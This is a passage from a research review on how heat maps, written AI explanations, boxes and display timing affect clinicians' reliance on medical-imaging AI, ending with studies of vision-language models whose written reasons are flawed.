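Some neurosurgeons in the glioma study wanted a written description as well as colour, and Jabbour's team also thought that text might be better than an image at explaining how a model works. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written reasons on chest X-rays. Readers preferred the written reasons but accepted more wrong advice with them than with heat maps.

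### One classifier presented as four AI systems

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the UK and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions, with the conditions in random order. For every X-ray, the software showed some context about the patient and suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. It gave a Grad-CAM heat map in one condition, a written reason in another, both in a third and no explanation in the fourth. The participant then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

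Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next. In fact the same classifier made all the predictions. The team selected cases so that the classifier was right on 70 per cent of the cases in each condition.

A text generator attached to the classifier wrote the reasons. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence on the X-ray, including where the evidence is, how large it is and how certain the radiologist was. For a new X-ray, the classifier predicts a finding, and the generator uses the same image features to write a reason supporting that finding, even when the prediction is wrong.

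The advice always named a finding, so a participant who rejected wrong advice had the right answer. Accuracy after wrong advice therefore measures overreliance more directly here than in Prinster's experiment.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggested finding was present, and the majority view determined whether the advice counted as correct. They also rated the clinical correctness of the heat map, the written reason and the two together on a scale from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split these ratings at the median and treated explanations in the upper half as correct and those in the lower half as incorrect. Pairing correct or incorrect advice with a correct or incorrect explanation gives four combinations.

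| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Convincing: the AI correctly suggests pneumonia, and participants are highly accurate, especially with the written reason. | Confusing: the AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid in the lungs), but participants do worse than without an explanation. |
| **Advice wrong** | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs), and the explanations lead participants to agree. | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), and the poor explanations help participants notice the error. |

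An explanation can be clinically correct even when the advice is wrong, for example when a heat map highlights a real opacity but the AI names the wrong cause.

A reader who judges the advice by its explanation will usually be right when both are correct (the convincing cases) or both are incorrect (the revealing cases), but will usually be wrong when only one is correct (the confusing and misleading cases).

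### Accuracy in matched and mismatched cases

Kayser and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays. The table gives its main estimates in percentage points.

| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Written reason against heat map | −6.2 |
| Advice wrong | Written reason against both together | −7.3 |
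| Advice right, explanation incorrect | Written reason against heat map | +6.6 |
| Advice right, explanation incorrect | Written reason against both together | +5.7 |
| Explanation and advice mismatched | Heat map against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Explanation and advice mismatched | Both together against no explanation | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |
| Explanation and advice matched | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 |
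| Explanation and advice matched | Both together against heat map | +4.5 |
| Explanation and advice matched | Both together against written reason | +7.1 |

Participants tended to accept advice that came with a written reason, even when the reason was poor. This helped them when the advice was right but the explanation was wrong, and hurt them when the advice was wrong. In the misleading cases, they were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI with a written reason than with no explanation.

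The clinicians' response to heat maps depended more on what the map showed. They were more likely to accept the advice when the map was clinically correct and more likely to reject it when the map was incorrect. Clinicians would have to use maps this way to catch errors, but this also explains the loss of 4.9 points in mismatched cases.

When explanation and advice matched, participants did best with the map and the text together. Their estimated accuracy was 76.5 per cent with a written reason alone, and the differences in the table put it at about 77 per cent without an explanation, 79 per cent with a heat map and 84 per cent with both. (Elsewhere in the paper, the gain from both over no explanation is 4.3 points instead of 6.3, and it is unclear why.)

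Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined information from the text and the heat map. A reader can check whether the feature named in the text is in the area marked on the map. If the text describes an opacity at the base of the right lung but the map highlights the left shoulder, the reader can notice a contradiction that neither explanation would reveal alone. The experiment did not test this account directly.

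### Why the averages came out equal

The explanations had effects in opposite directions that cancelled out, so accuracy over all the cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. A study that reported only overall accuracy might have concluded that explanations make no difference.

Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 cases. Readers with written reasons accept about 2 more of the 30 wrong suggestions than readers with heat maps do (6.2 per cent of 30). If the two groups are equally accurate overall, readers with written reasons must also accept about 2 more of the 70 right suggestions. The total of about 4 extra acceptances per 100 cases fits the published rates of agreement with the AI, which were 67.3 per cent for written reasons and an average of 63.8 per cent for the other types of explanation.

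Accepting more wrong advice affects patients differently from accepting more right advice. Wrong advice in this experiment always reported a finding that was absent, so accepting it could lead to unneeded treatment, such as diuretics for a patient without heart failure. Accepting more of the right advice means missing fewer real findings. The average gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed pneumonia.

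The tie also depends on the team's choice to make the AI right in 70 per cent of cases. If readers responded to each suggestion as they did in the study, written reasons would beat heat maps by about 2 points overall with an AI that was right in 90 per cent of cases, and lose by about 2 points with one that was right in 50 per cent.

An experiment on skin disease showed the same opposing effects but a different average effect. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with the help of an AI that was right on 10 and wrong on 2. GPT-4V, a large language model, wrote the reasons. The table shows the change in people's accuracy from its unaided level, in percentage points.

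| What accompanied the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons did the most damage when the AI was wrong, but they still had the best average because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, they would lose their advantage over the plain prediction if the AI were wrong in more than about 42 per cent of cases.

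The lay people also paid little attention to how good the written reasons were. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness in diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained 11.7 points more from a written reason than from a heat map. Xu and colleagues attribute the text's appeal to its fluency, since it offers a complete story, whereas a heat map leaves the interpretation to the viewer. The text rarely described signs that were absent, but it often cited melanoma criteria that were only partly present or hard to see.

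### Readers liked heat maps least

At the end of the chest X-ray experiment, participants ranked the four supposed AI systems.

| System | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Both together | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

The readers also estimated that the system with heat maps was on average 17 per cent less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both gave equally accurate advice. Yet they rejected more of the wrong advice when they had heat maps. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably choose written reasons, with which the readers caught fewer errors.

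Heat maps may have ranked low partly because they expose mistakes. A reader who sees colour on the wrong part of the chest will remember that the system erred, while a reader who accepts a fluent but false sentence may never find out. The maps were also coarse, because the classifier's last layer had a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and this may have lowered their ranking too. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

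During the task, participants also rated how useful each explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right. Written reasons again scored highest. But participants rated all types of explanation higher when they agreed with the AI, and this gap was larger for written reasons than for heat maps. Some of the high ratings for written reasons may therefore reflect agreement with the AI's conclusion rather than the usefulness of the text.

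These ratings had some value. Participants rated every type of explanation higher on cases they answered correctly than on cases they got wrong. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they found less clinically correct heat maps more useful. This is some of the best evidence in the study that readers used bad maps to detect errors. Written reasons did not show the same pattern.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that gave its reasons in text and marked regions of the image. In a reader study of 116 clinicians, these explanations raised trust in the system and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses compared with unexplained AI advice, but did not improve their accuracy. Trust rose more when the explanation resembled the one the clinician would have given. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025)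 do report a gain in accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, so the earlier result may not hold for every version of such a system.

### What clinical correctness implies about plausible maps

The radiologists in the chest X-ray study rated how clinically correct the explanations were, which Kayser and colleagues distinguish from both plausibility and faithfulness. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about plausible maps.

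For heat maps, though, the rating is close to an expert's judgement of plausibility. The radiologists had no CT scan to show what was in the lungs, so they compared the colour with the X-ray and with what they knew about the suggested disease, much as the neurosurgeons did when they rated maps of brain tumours. It is reasonable to infer that a map that looks right to an expert makes a less expert reader more willing to accept the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

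The inference is weaker for maps that look right to the reader but not to an expert. A medical student might be convinced by colour over a normal blood vessel near the heart, while a radiologist would rate that map poorly. If the advice was wrong, the study would count the map as revealing even though it had misled the student. The experiment would have tested plausibility more directly if participants had rated how convincing each map was before answering.

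The team also could not assign good and bad explanations to X-rays at random, because the software determined the quality of each explanation. A wrong suggestion with a well-rated map probably came from an X-ray with a real abnormality that resembled the suggested disease, and such an X-ray might mislead readers even without a map. A comparison with the condition without explanations helps, since participants read the same 80 X-rays there. But those readings had no explanation to rate, so the team sorted them by the average rating of the other explanations for the same X-ray. The compared groups may therefore have contained somewhat different X-rays.

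The ratings provide no evidence of faithfulness. The team chose Grad-CAM because it is widely used and had done best in Saporta's comparison with radiologists' outlines, which did not test faithfulness. The faithfulness of the written reasons is harder to trust than that of the heat maps. The generator worked from the classifier's image features, but it had learned to write what a radiologist would write about the predicted finding, and the evidence a radiologist would cite may not be what raised the classifier's score.

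The radiologists generally rated explanations for wrong advice as much less correct than explanations for right advice. By the Bayes calculation, a map that looks wrong should then lower a reader's confidence in the prediction. This seems more encouraging than the results for the 16 heat-map methods on brain and knee scans, few of which produced less plausible maps for wrong predictions. But the radiologists already had an opinion of the advice when they rated the explanation. They rated how correctly the map explained advice they thought was right, or how correctly it highlighted findings relevant to advice they thought was wrong. They may have marked a map down because they had rejected the advice. A clinician at work has to judge the map without knowing whether the advice is right.

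The study also can't show how often misleading maps would appear in a hospital, because the team chose cases to spread the radiologists' ratings as evenly as possible. It selected 80 of the 160 cases they had rated.

Participants in Kayser's study made better use of bad heat maps than the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, who remained well below their usual accuracy even when the map highlighted the bones. Kayser's participants had passed a short test in reading chest X-rays, and the most accurate fifth earned double pay. They also had to rate the explanation after every case, partly to make them engage with it. Any of these could explain the difference. Clinicians may be able to use an odd map as a warning if they can read the X-ray and something prompts them to check, but nothing on a busy ward prompts them to do so.

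### Twenty-four X-rays with wrong advice

The AI was wrong on 24 of the 80 X-rays (30 per cent). All the results about overreliance and about misleading or revealing explanations come from those 24, though many people read each one. In the statistical model, the variance in accuracy between X-rays was five times the variance between participants (0.295 against 0.059). Adding X-rays with wrong advice would therefore make these results more certain, but adding participants would do little.

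Kayser and colleagues compared many pairs of conditions, so some differences could have reached significance by chance. They repeated the analysis with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results. The gain from matched heat maps and text together remained significant. The harm from mismatched heat maps and the gaps between written reasons and heat maps were significant only before the correction, at the 0.05 threshold, so they deserve less confidence.

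Each participant spent about an hour on the study and saw only 20 cases from each supposed system. Someone who used one system for months might learn that its sentences are always fluent and stop treating fluency as evidence. They might also stop reading the explanations to save time. The average case took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a written reason and 43.1 with both. Participants did not spend significantly longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

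The team recruited non-specialists because they are the clinicians most likely to benefit from such software, so the results may not apply to radiologists. To study the effect of expertise, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs and type in their answers. Written reasons raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, less than the 25.8 points from a plain prediction. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but the difference between the prediction alone and written reasons was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). With written reasons, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

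Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, because it hardly changed their accuracy. But their accuracy had little room to fall, since without AI their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience protects against wrong advice, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

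## When and how the map is shown to the reader

The neurosurgeons who graded gliomas saw each heat map only after they had committed to a grade twice. Kayser's readers saw the explanation together with the AI's advice. Even with the same model and map, this order could affect how much the map persuades readers and how much it helps them check the advice. Several experiments have varied the display or recorded decisions at each step.

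### Fewer missed cancers with a box

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether to recommend a follow-up CT scan.

The first session had no AI. In the other three, a supposed AI program labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". The researchers chose the labels themselves and made 12 wrong, calling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. They also told the radiologists whether the patient's file would keep the AI's result. In the last session, a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "abnormal". The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

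| Session | Cancers missed (4 X-rays) | False alarms (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label only, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label only, result not kept | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels led to more errors in every AI session. When the AI result was kept on file, radiologists missed fewer cancers with the box than without it (p = 0.04). The drop in false alarms was not significant (p = 0.19), although the paper's key points present both as improvements.

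Radiologists missed fewer cancers even though those four X-rays had no box. The program had labelled them normal, and it drew boxes only on X-rays it called abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort. A radiologist who didn't have to search one X-ray for the suspicious spot would have had more attention left for the next, and could contradict the AI when it wrongly called it normal.

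This explanation is plausible but untested, and the study's design allows others. The session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. They may also have become more sceptical of the AI. Eight of the boxes surrounded tissue without cancer, and a radiologist who noticed a few of these might have stopped relying on the "normal" labels too.

The sample was also very small. The analysis included five radiologists, after the team excluded a sixth who had not fully believed the cover story. Each radiologist read four missed cancers per session, making 20 readings in total, so the difference between 33.0 and 20.7 per cent amounts to two or three readings.

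Eye tracking could test the workload account by measuring whether radiologists search unmarked X-rays more thoroughly when other X-rays have boxes. A pilot study by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, could provide this kind of evidence. It used 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass, and boxes with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent. At that sensitivity, about 24 of the 120 would have no box. However, the study had only three radiologists, too few to settle the question.

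Older eye-tracking work suggests how much a box could help. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine sorted radiologists' errors in finding lung nodules. In about 30 per cent of the errors, the radiologists never looked at the nodule. In another 25 per cent, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45 per cent, they looked for longer and still made the wrong decision. A box can direct the eye to a nodule, but it does little to help a radiologist who has already studied the spot decide what it is.

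### Keeping the AI's result on file

Radiologists in Bernstein's experiment also raised more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0 per cent, against 80.5 per cent when they believed it would not, p = 0.03). They missed more cancers too, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result seems legally safer. If a radiologist dismisses an abnormality the AI reported and the patient turns out to have cancer, the file will show that the radiologist had a warning.

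The radiologists knew that they were in a study and could not be sued over these patients. The effect might be larger in a hospital, but the experiment can't establish that. No session showed a box with a result that would not be saved in the file, so it is also unknown whether a box would weaken the pressure to agree.

Deleting AI results would have a drawback that the experiment did not measure. A hospital needs a record of what the AI reported and what the radiologist decided in order to find out how often each was wrong.

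### A heat map before the diagnosis

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), readers saw the heat map before they knew the AI's conclusion. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them). Each was randomly assigned three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand.

Participants first judged whether each image showed an abnormality, then judged it again with a Grad-CAM heat map. After the last image of each examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The model had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

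| Participants' accuracy | Before any AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |

The heat map did not improve accuracy, but the diagnosis did when the model was right (p = 0.007 compared with no AI). The published rows don't quite add up, so small differences between them mean little, but this main pattern is clear enough.

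On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy averaged over the two groups fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent after readers saw the heat map (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the maps were too coarse and caused confusion. Showing the map before the diagnosis may also have lowered accuracy. Without a diagnosis, a reader can't tell whether colour on the wrist marks evidence of a fracture or the area that most influenced a model that found none, and so has no claim to check against the image.

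Students said the heat map still changed their minds in 23.5 per cent of their responses, and radiographers in 14.3 per cent. After the diagnosis, the figures were 32.7 and 19.3 per cent. When the model was wrong, students ended up 9.6 percentage points less accurate than without AI, and radiographers 4.3 points.

Participants judged single images at the first two steps but saw every view before giving their last answer, which may explain part of the final improvement. Many also worked on poor screens, and 43 per cent used a mobile phone. These problems make the low accuracy a poor guide to clinical practice, but they don't explain why the model's diagnosis helped mainly when it was right.

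### Maps that readers open themselves

Software can also leave the heat map hidden until a reader asks for it. In theory, clinicians would open it when they had doubts and ignore it otherwise. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) used this design in a pilot study of mammography. The 92 radiologists each examined 15 cases and scored each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI's suggested score and the heat map each appeared only after a click.

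The AI was again simulated. The researchers made 8 of the 30 suggested scores wrong, six by one point and two by two points. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps, colouring the areas most likely to count as diseased.

Radiologists opened the suggestion in 84 per cent of the cases, and the heat map in 83 per cent of those where it was available. In 52 per cent they opened the heat map first and then the suggestion, the same order that Rainey's team had imposed. They opened the suggestion first and then the map only 9 per cent of the time, and this is the order they would need to check the suggestion against the map. Many may instead have used the map to decide where to look.

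The radiologists scored 78 per cent of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28 per cent when it was wrong. We can't attribute the whole 50-point gap to the suggestions, because the breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to score and no group worked without AI. But the radiologists' errors generally went in the same direction as the AI's, which is good evidence that the suggestions influenced them.

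One group had no explanation, another could open the heat map, and a third could also see a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Radiologists looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent of cases. Four more groups had every explanation available, and three of these first watched a video that praised medical AI, criticised it or did both. The videos made no significant difference either, so a general warning about AI seems to have little effect here.

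Radiologists kept the heat maps open for only 13 per cent of the examination, or about 10 seconds of an average 79. They took 89 seconds on average when they opened a wrong suggestion but still gave the right score, and 95 seconds when they opened a correct suggestion but wrongly chose a higher score. The extra time may therefore show only that a radiologist was struggling with a disagreement, rather than that slower reading catches errors.

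If readers choose when to see a map, a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI has little reason to ask for one, a weakness that also appeared in the glioma study.

### Reading first, then reviewing the AI's marks

In a committed first reading, clinicians must record their own answer before they see the AI's. This gives them a judgement to compare with the advice and lets them search the image before a mark draws their attention to one place. It is an example of cognitive forcing, a term for design features that make people think before they accept advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to wrong AI suggestions unless the software included such features.

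Older studies of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on scans, give some evidence that it matters when the marks appear. Rezazade Mehrizi's team cites findings that radiologists read faster when the marks were visible from the start, but detected less disease than without the software. A poor system did more harm when its marks were visible from the start than when radiologists saw them only after their own search.

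Kraft and colleagues tested the timing and transparency of AI help on sleep recordings instead of images. Eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. The AI suggested where arousals began. The transparent version also displayed its confidence and highlighted the parts of the signals that had most influenced its suggestions, much as a heat map does. Scorers had this help either from the start or only when reviewing their own unaided scoring.

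The table shows results measured against the hospital's original labels. F1 combines the share of real arousals the scorer found with the share of the scorer's marks that were real, and a perfect score is 1.

| Form of help | Median time | F1, scorer with AI | F1, AI alone | Scorer's F1 divided by AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 18 minutes | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Transparent, from the start | 36 minutes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
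| Opaque, after a first reading | 38 minutes | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Transparent, after a first reading | 66 minutes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30 per cent when scorers used the AI for review. That figure compares the ratios in the last column (0.90 and 0.69). The scorers' own F1 was only about 13 per cent higher with transparency (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the increase in the ratio came from the AI doing worse on the recording used for the transparent condition.

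Each condition used one recording, the same for all eight scorers, so the effect of the display can't be separated from the difficulty of the recording. Scorers achieved nearly the same F1 in 18 minutes with opaque help from the start as in 66 minutes with a first reading followed by transparent review. But they undercounted the total number of arousals, which matters for diagnosis, by about 24 percentage points less when they used the AI only for review.

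The AI had learned from the hospital's labels, so scorers who followed it would tend to move closer to those labels. Kraft and colleagues therefore also compared the scorers with a consensus built mainly from the scorers' own unaided work, using the two recordings they had first scored alone. Against this consensus, AI help did not improve the average F1, which was 0.57 before and after. Scorers found more of the consensus arousals (84 per cent, up from 69), but a smaller share of their marks matched the consensus (44 per cent, down from 51).

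During the review, the scorers mostly added events that the AI had suggested and deleted few of their own marks. They generally added more with the transparent display than with the opaque one. So even after a complete first reading, the explanations seem to have persuaded scorers more than they helped them check. One scorer who had the opaque display from the start finished in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had marked.

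Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none, and most preferred to have its help from the start. A hospital that requires staff to read first without help is therefore asking them to use the slower design, which they like less. The extra time would probably shrink with practice, because the scorers were new to the software and had to engage with its explanations.

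### Asking readers for their reasons

Software could also make clinicians give a reason before they accept the AI's answer, such as the feature inside the marked area that supports it. None of these experiments tested this requirement. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) came closest. Participants reading knee X-rays had to tick the signs of osteoarthritis they saw, give a diagnosis and rate their confidence before the AI's diagnosis and heat map appeared.

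The checklist did not make the first diagnosis more accurate. Judged by the data set's original labels, participants were right 60.4 per cent of the time after using it, the same rate as in a separate session without the checklist or AI. But these were untrained teenagers, who might tick a sign without being able to recognise it, so a radiologist's reasons would be more informative. Participants also completed the checklist before seeing the AI's advice, so the study can't show whether having to justify agreeing with the AI would reduce overreliance.

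If a hospital asks clinicians to give reasons, it should probably ask both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree. Requiring an explanation only when a clinician overrules the AI makes agreeing quicker. The radiologists in Bernstein's study already seemed reluctant to contradict a recorded result, and extra paperwork would add to that reluctance.

### When the reference diagnosis is in doubt

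Measuring overreliance requires knowing when the AI is wrong. Baltay and colleagues tested how much measured overreliance changes when experts disagree about the diagnosis. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students, aged 15 to 18, assessed 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, in sessions 28 days apart. None had medical training, so their scores are not an estimate of how clinicians would behave.

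The researchers first scored the students against the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from. One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images independently. After discussion, they graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, between a healthy knee and definite osteoarthritis.

When answers were scored against the original labels, AI help raised students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent (p = 0.002). On the 27 images that the panel could classify, accuracy scored against the panel's diagnoses rose from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, where the AI moved students towards the original label.

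Overreliance also changed. Baltay and colleagues report it as a share of all readings with AI. The last column, calculated from their figures, instead gives the share of wrong advice that students accepted, as in the other experiments.

| Reference diagnosis | Images | Overreliance, share of all readings | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original labels | 27 | 11.4% | 44% |
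| Panel's diagnoses | 27 | 7.8% | 35% |

The students' decisions are the same throughout. The first fall comes from dropping the doubtful images, and the second comes from changing the diagnosis of five images. If all the doubtful knees count as healthy, overreliance occurs in about 14 per cent of readings, mostly because students accept false alarms. If they all count as diseased, it occurs in about 21 per cent, entirely because students accept AI predictions that miss disease.

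The panel's diagnoses may be wrong. Before their discussion, its members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also graded higher on average than the original readers. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the results depended on which of two expert standards was used.

The same problem could affect clinicians' scores wherever the diagnosis is uncertain, as it was for one of the glioma scans. It is less likely to affect Bernstein's figures, because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer and a CT scan had shown no nodule in the other patients.

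### What regulators require of marks and oversight

In the United States, a product's legal class helps determine whether a radiologist sees a mark on the scan. Triage software alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent so that they read those first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a separate class for this software in January 2020 with *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, excludes software that marks or highlights a location in the original image. The FDA entry for the class likewise limits what clinicians receive from the image analysis to triage and notification.

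Software that marks suspected disease, for example with a box, is classified separately from triage software. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists medical image analyzers under 892.2070 and software for detection and diagnosis under 892.2090. A company that adds such a box to a triage product therefore can't treat it as a small change to the display.

The rules also require evidence suited to each purpose. *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, FindLaw's copy of the regulation for triage software, lists tests of the algorithm's accuracy and of whether clinicians review urgent scans sooner. Neither test would show whether a mark helps a radiologist reject a false alarm.

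Leaving out the box keeps it from drawing attention away from the rest of the scan, but the AI can still influence the radiologist. Knowing that the software flagged a scan is something like seeing Bernstein's "abnormal" label without a box, because the radiologist has a reason to expect disease but isn't told where to check for it. A scan without an alert may seem safer than it is, as the X-rays wrongly labelled "normal" did.

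Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override the output. It does not prescribe a box, a heat map or a first reading without the AI. The radiologists in the mammography pilot were free to override every suggestion, but most still gave the wrong score when the suggestion was wrong. To show that oversight works, a provider would need to measure how often clinicians reject the system's errors with the display they will use in practice.

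## Vision-language models that write a reason and point to it

Most of the explanations described so far came from a separate step, such as a heat-map calculation or a radiologist drawing a box. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can give a diagnosis and a reason in one response. Some models also give the coordinates of an image region. Afroogh and colleagues call a language model's justification of its own output a self-explanation. A self-explanation resembles the written description that some neurosurgeons wanted beside their heat maps, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

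### Right answers with flawed reasons

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested an early model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4V, on 207 multiple-choice quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with five possible answers. (Qiao Jin, the first author, is not the Jin of the glioma studies.) The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians, one per specialty, answered the quizzes in their own field and then checked the model's reasons against the journal's official explanations.

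GPT-4V answered 81.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8 per cent from memory and 95.2 per cent when they could look things up. The difference between GPT-4V's score and the physicians' score from memory was not significant.

The physicians found at least one flaw in the model's explanations for 35.5 per cent of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169. The image description was flawed in 27.2 per cent of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4 per cent and the medical knowledge in 8.9 per cent. A correct answer with a wrong image description suggests the model got the answer some other way, perhaps from the wording of the question. But some flaws left the diagnosis well supported. In one case, the model correctly identified syphilis but did not attribute two skin lesions, seen from different angles, to the same cause.

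The physicians had the official explanation in front of them, which a clinician at work would not have. Those who answered more quizzes correctly also tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties. With only one physician per specialty, the study can't separate the physician's skill from the difficulty of the field. If skill explains the correlation, the clinicians who most need the model's help are also the least able to notice when its reasons are bad.

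### Removing or swapping the image

GPT-4V is now outdated. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, by removing or replacing the images in medical quizzes. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Questions | Original image | Changed input |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM quizzes | 80.9% | 67.6% (image removed) |
| JAMA quizzes | 86.6% | 82.9% (image removed) |
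| 175 NEJM quizzes that clinicians judged to need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% (image removed) |
| 40 NEJM quizzes with a closely matched image | 83.3% | 51.7% (image swapped) |

A model can score well without the image when the question describes the patient's symptoms, but the 175 quizzes in the third row gave almost no such clues. The answer options seem to have helped, because GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, when Gu's team replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones. Some of these quizzes, with their usual options, may have been in its training data. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4 per cent without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the safer response.

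For the swap, Gu's team chose a new image that matched one of the wrong options, making it the right answer. They take the drop in accuracy as evidence that models rely on superficial links between images and answers. The result also shows that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7 per cent. Its higher score means it changed its answer on at least a third of the quizzes. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) likewise found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4o at using evidence from images to refine its conclusions.

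How much accuracy a model loses without the image depends heavily on the questions. On radiology questions from Japanese licensing exams, *JMed48k* (2026) reports that the accuracy of proprietary models fell from 77.3 to 68.1 per cent. In *PathoJev* (2026), a pathology model lost between 6.7 and 35.5 percentage points on seven sets of questions and improved slightly on an eighth.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) calls a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. This is a reasonable test across many questions but too strict for one patient. If the symptoms suggest pneumonia and the X-ray confirms it, a model that reads both correctly may give the same answer without the X-ray.

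### Reasons for images that nobody supplied

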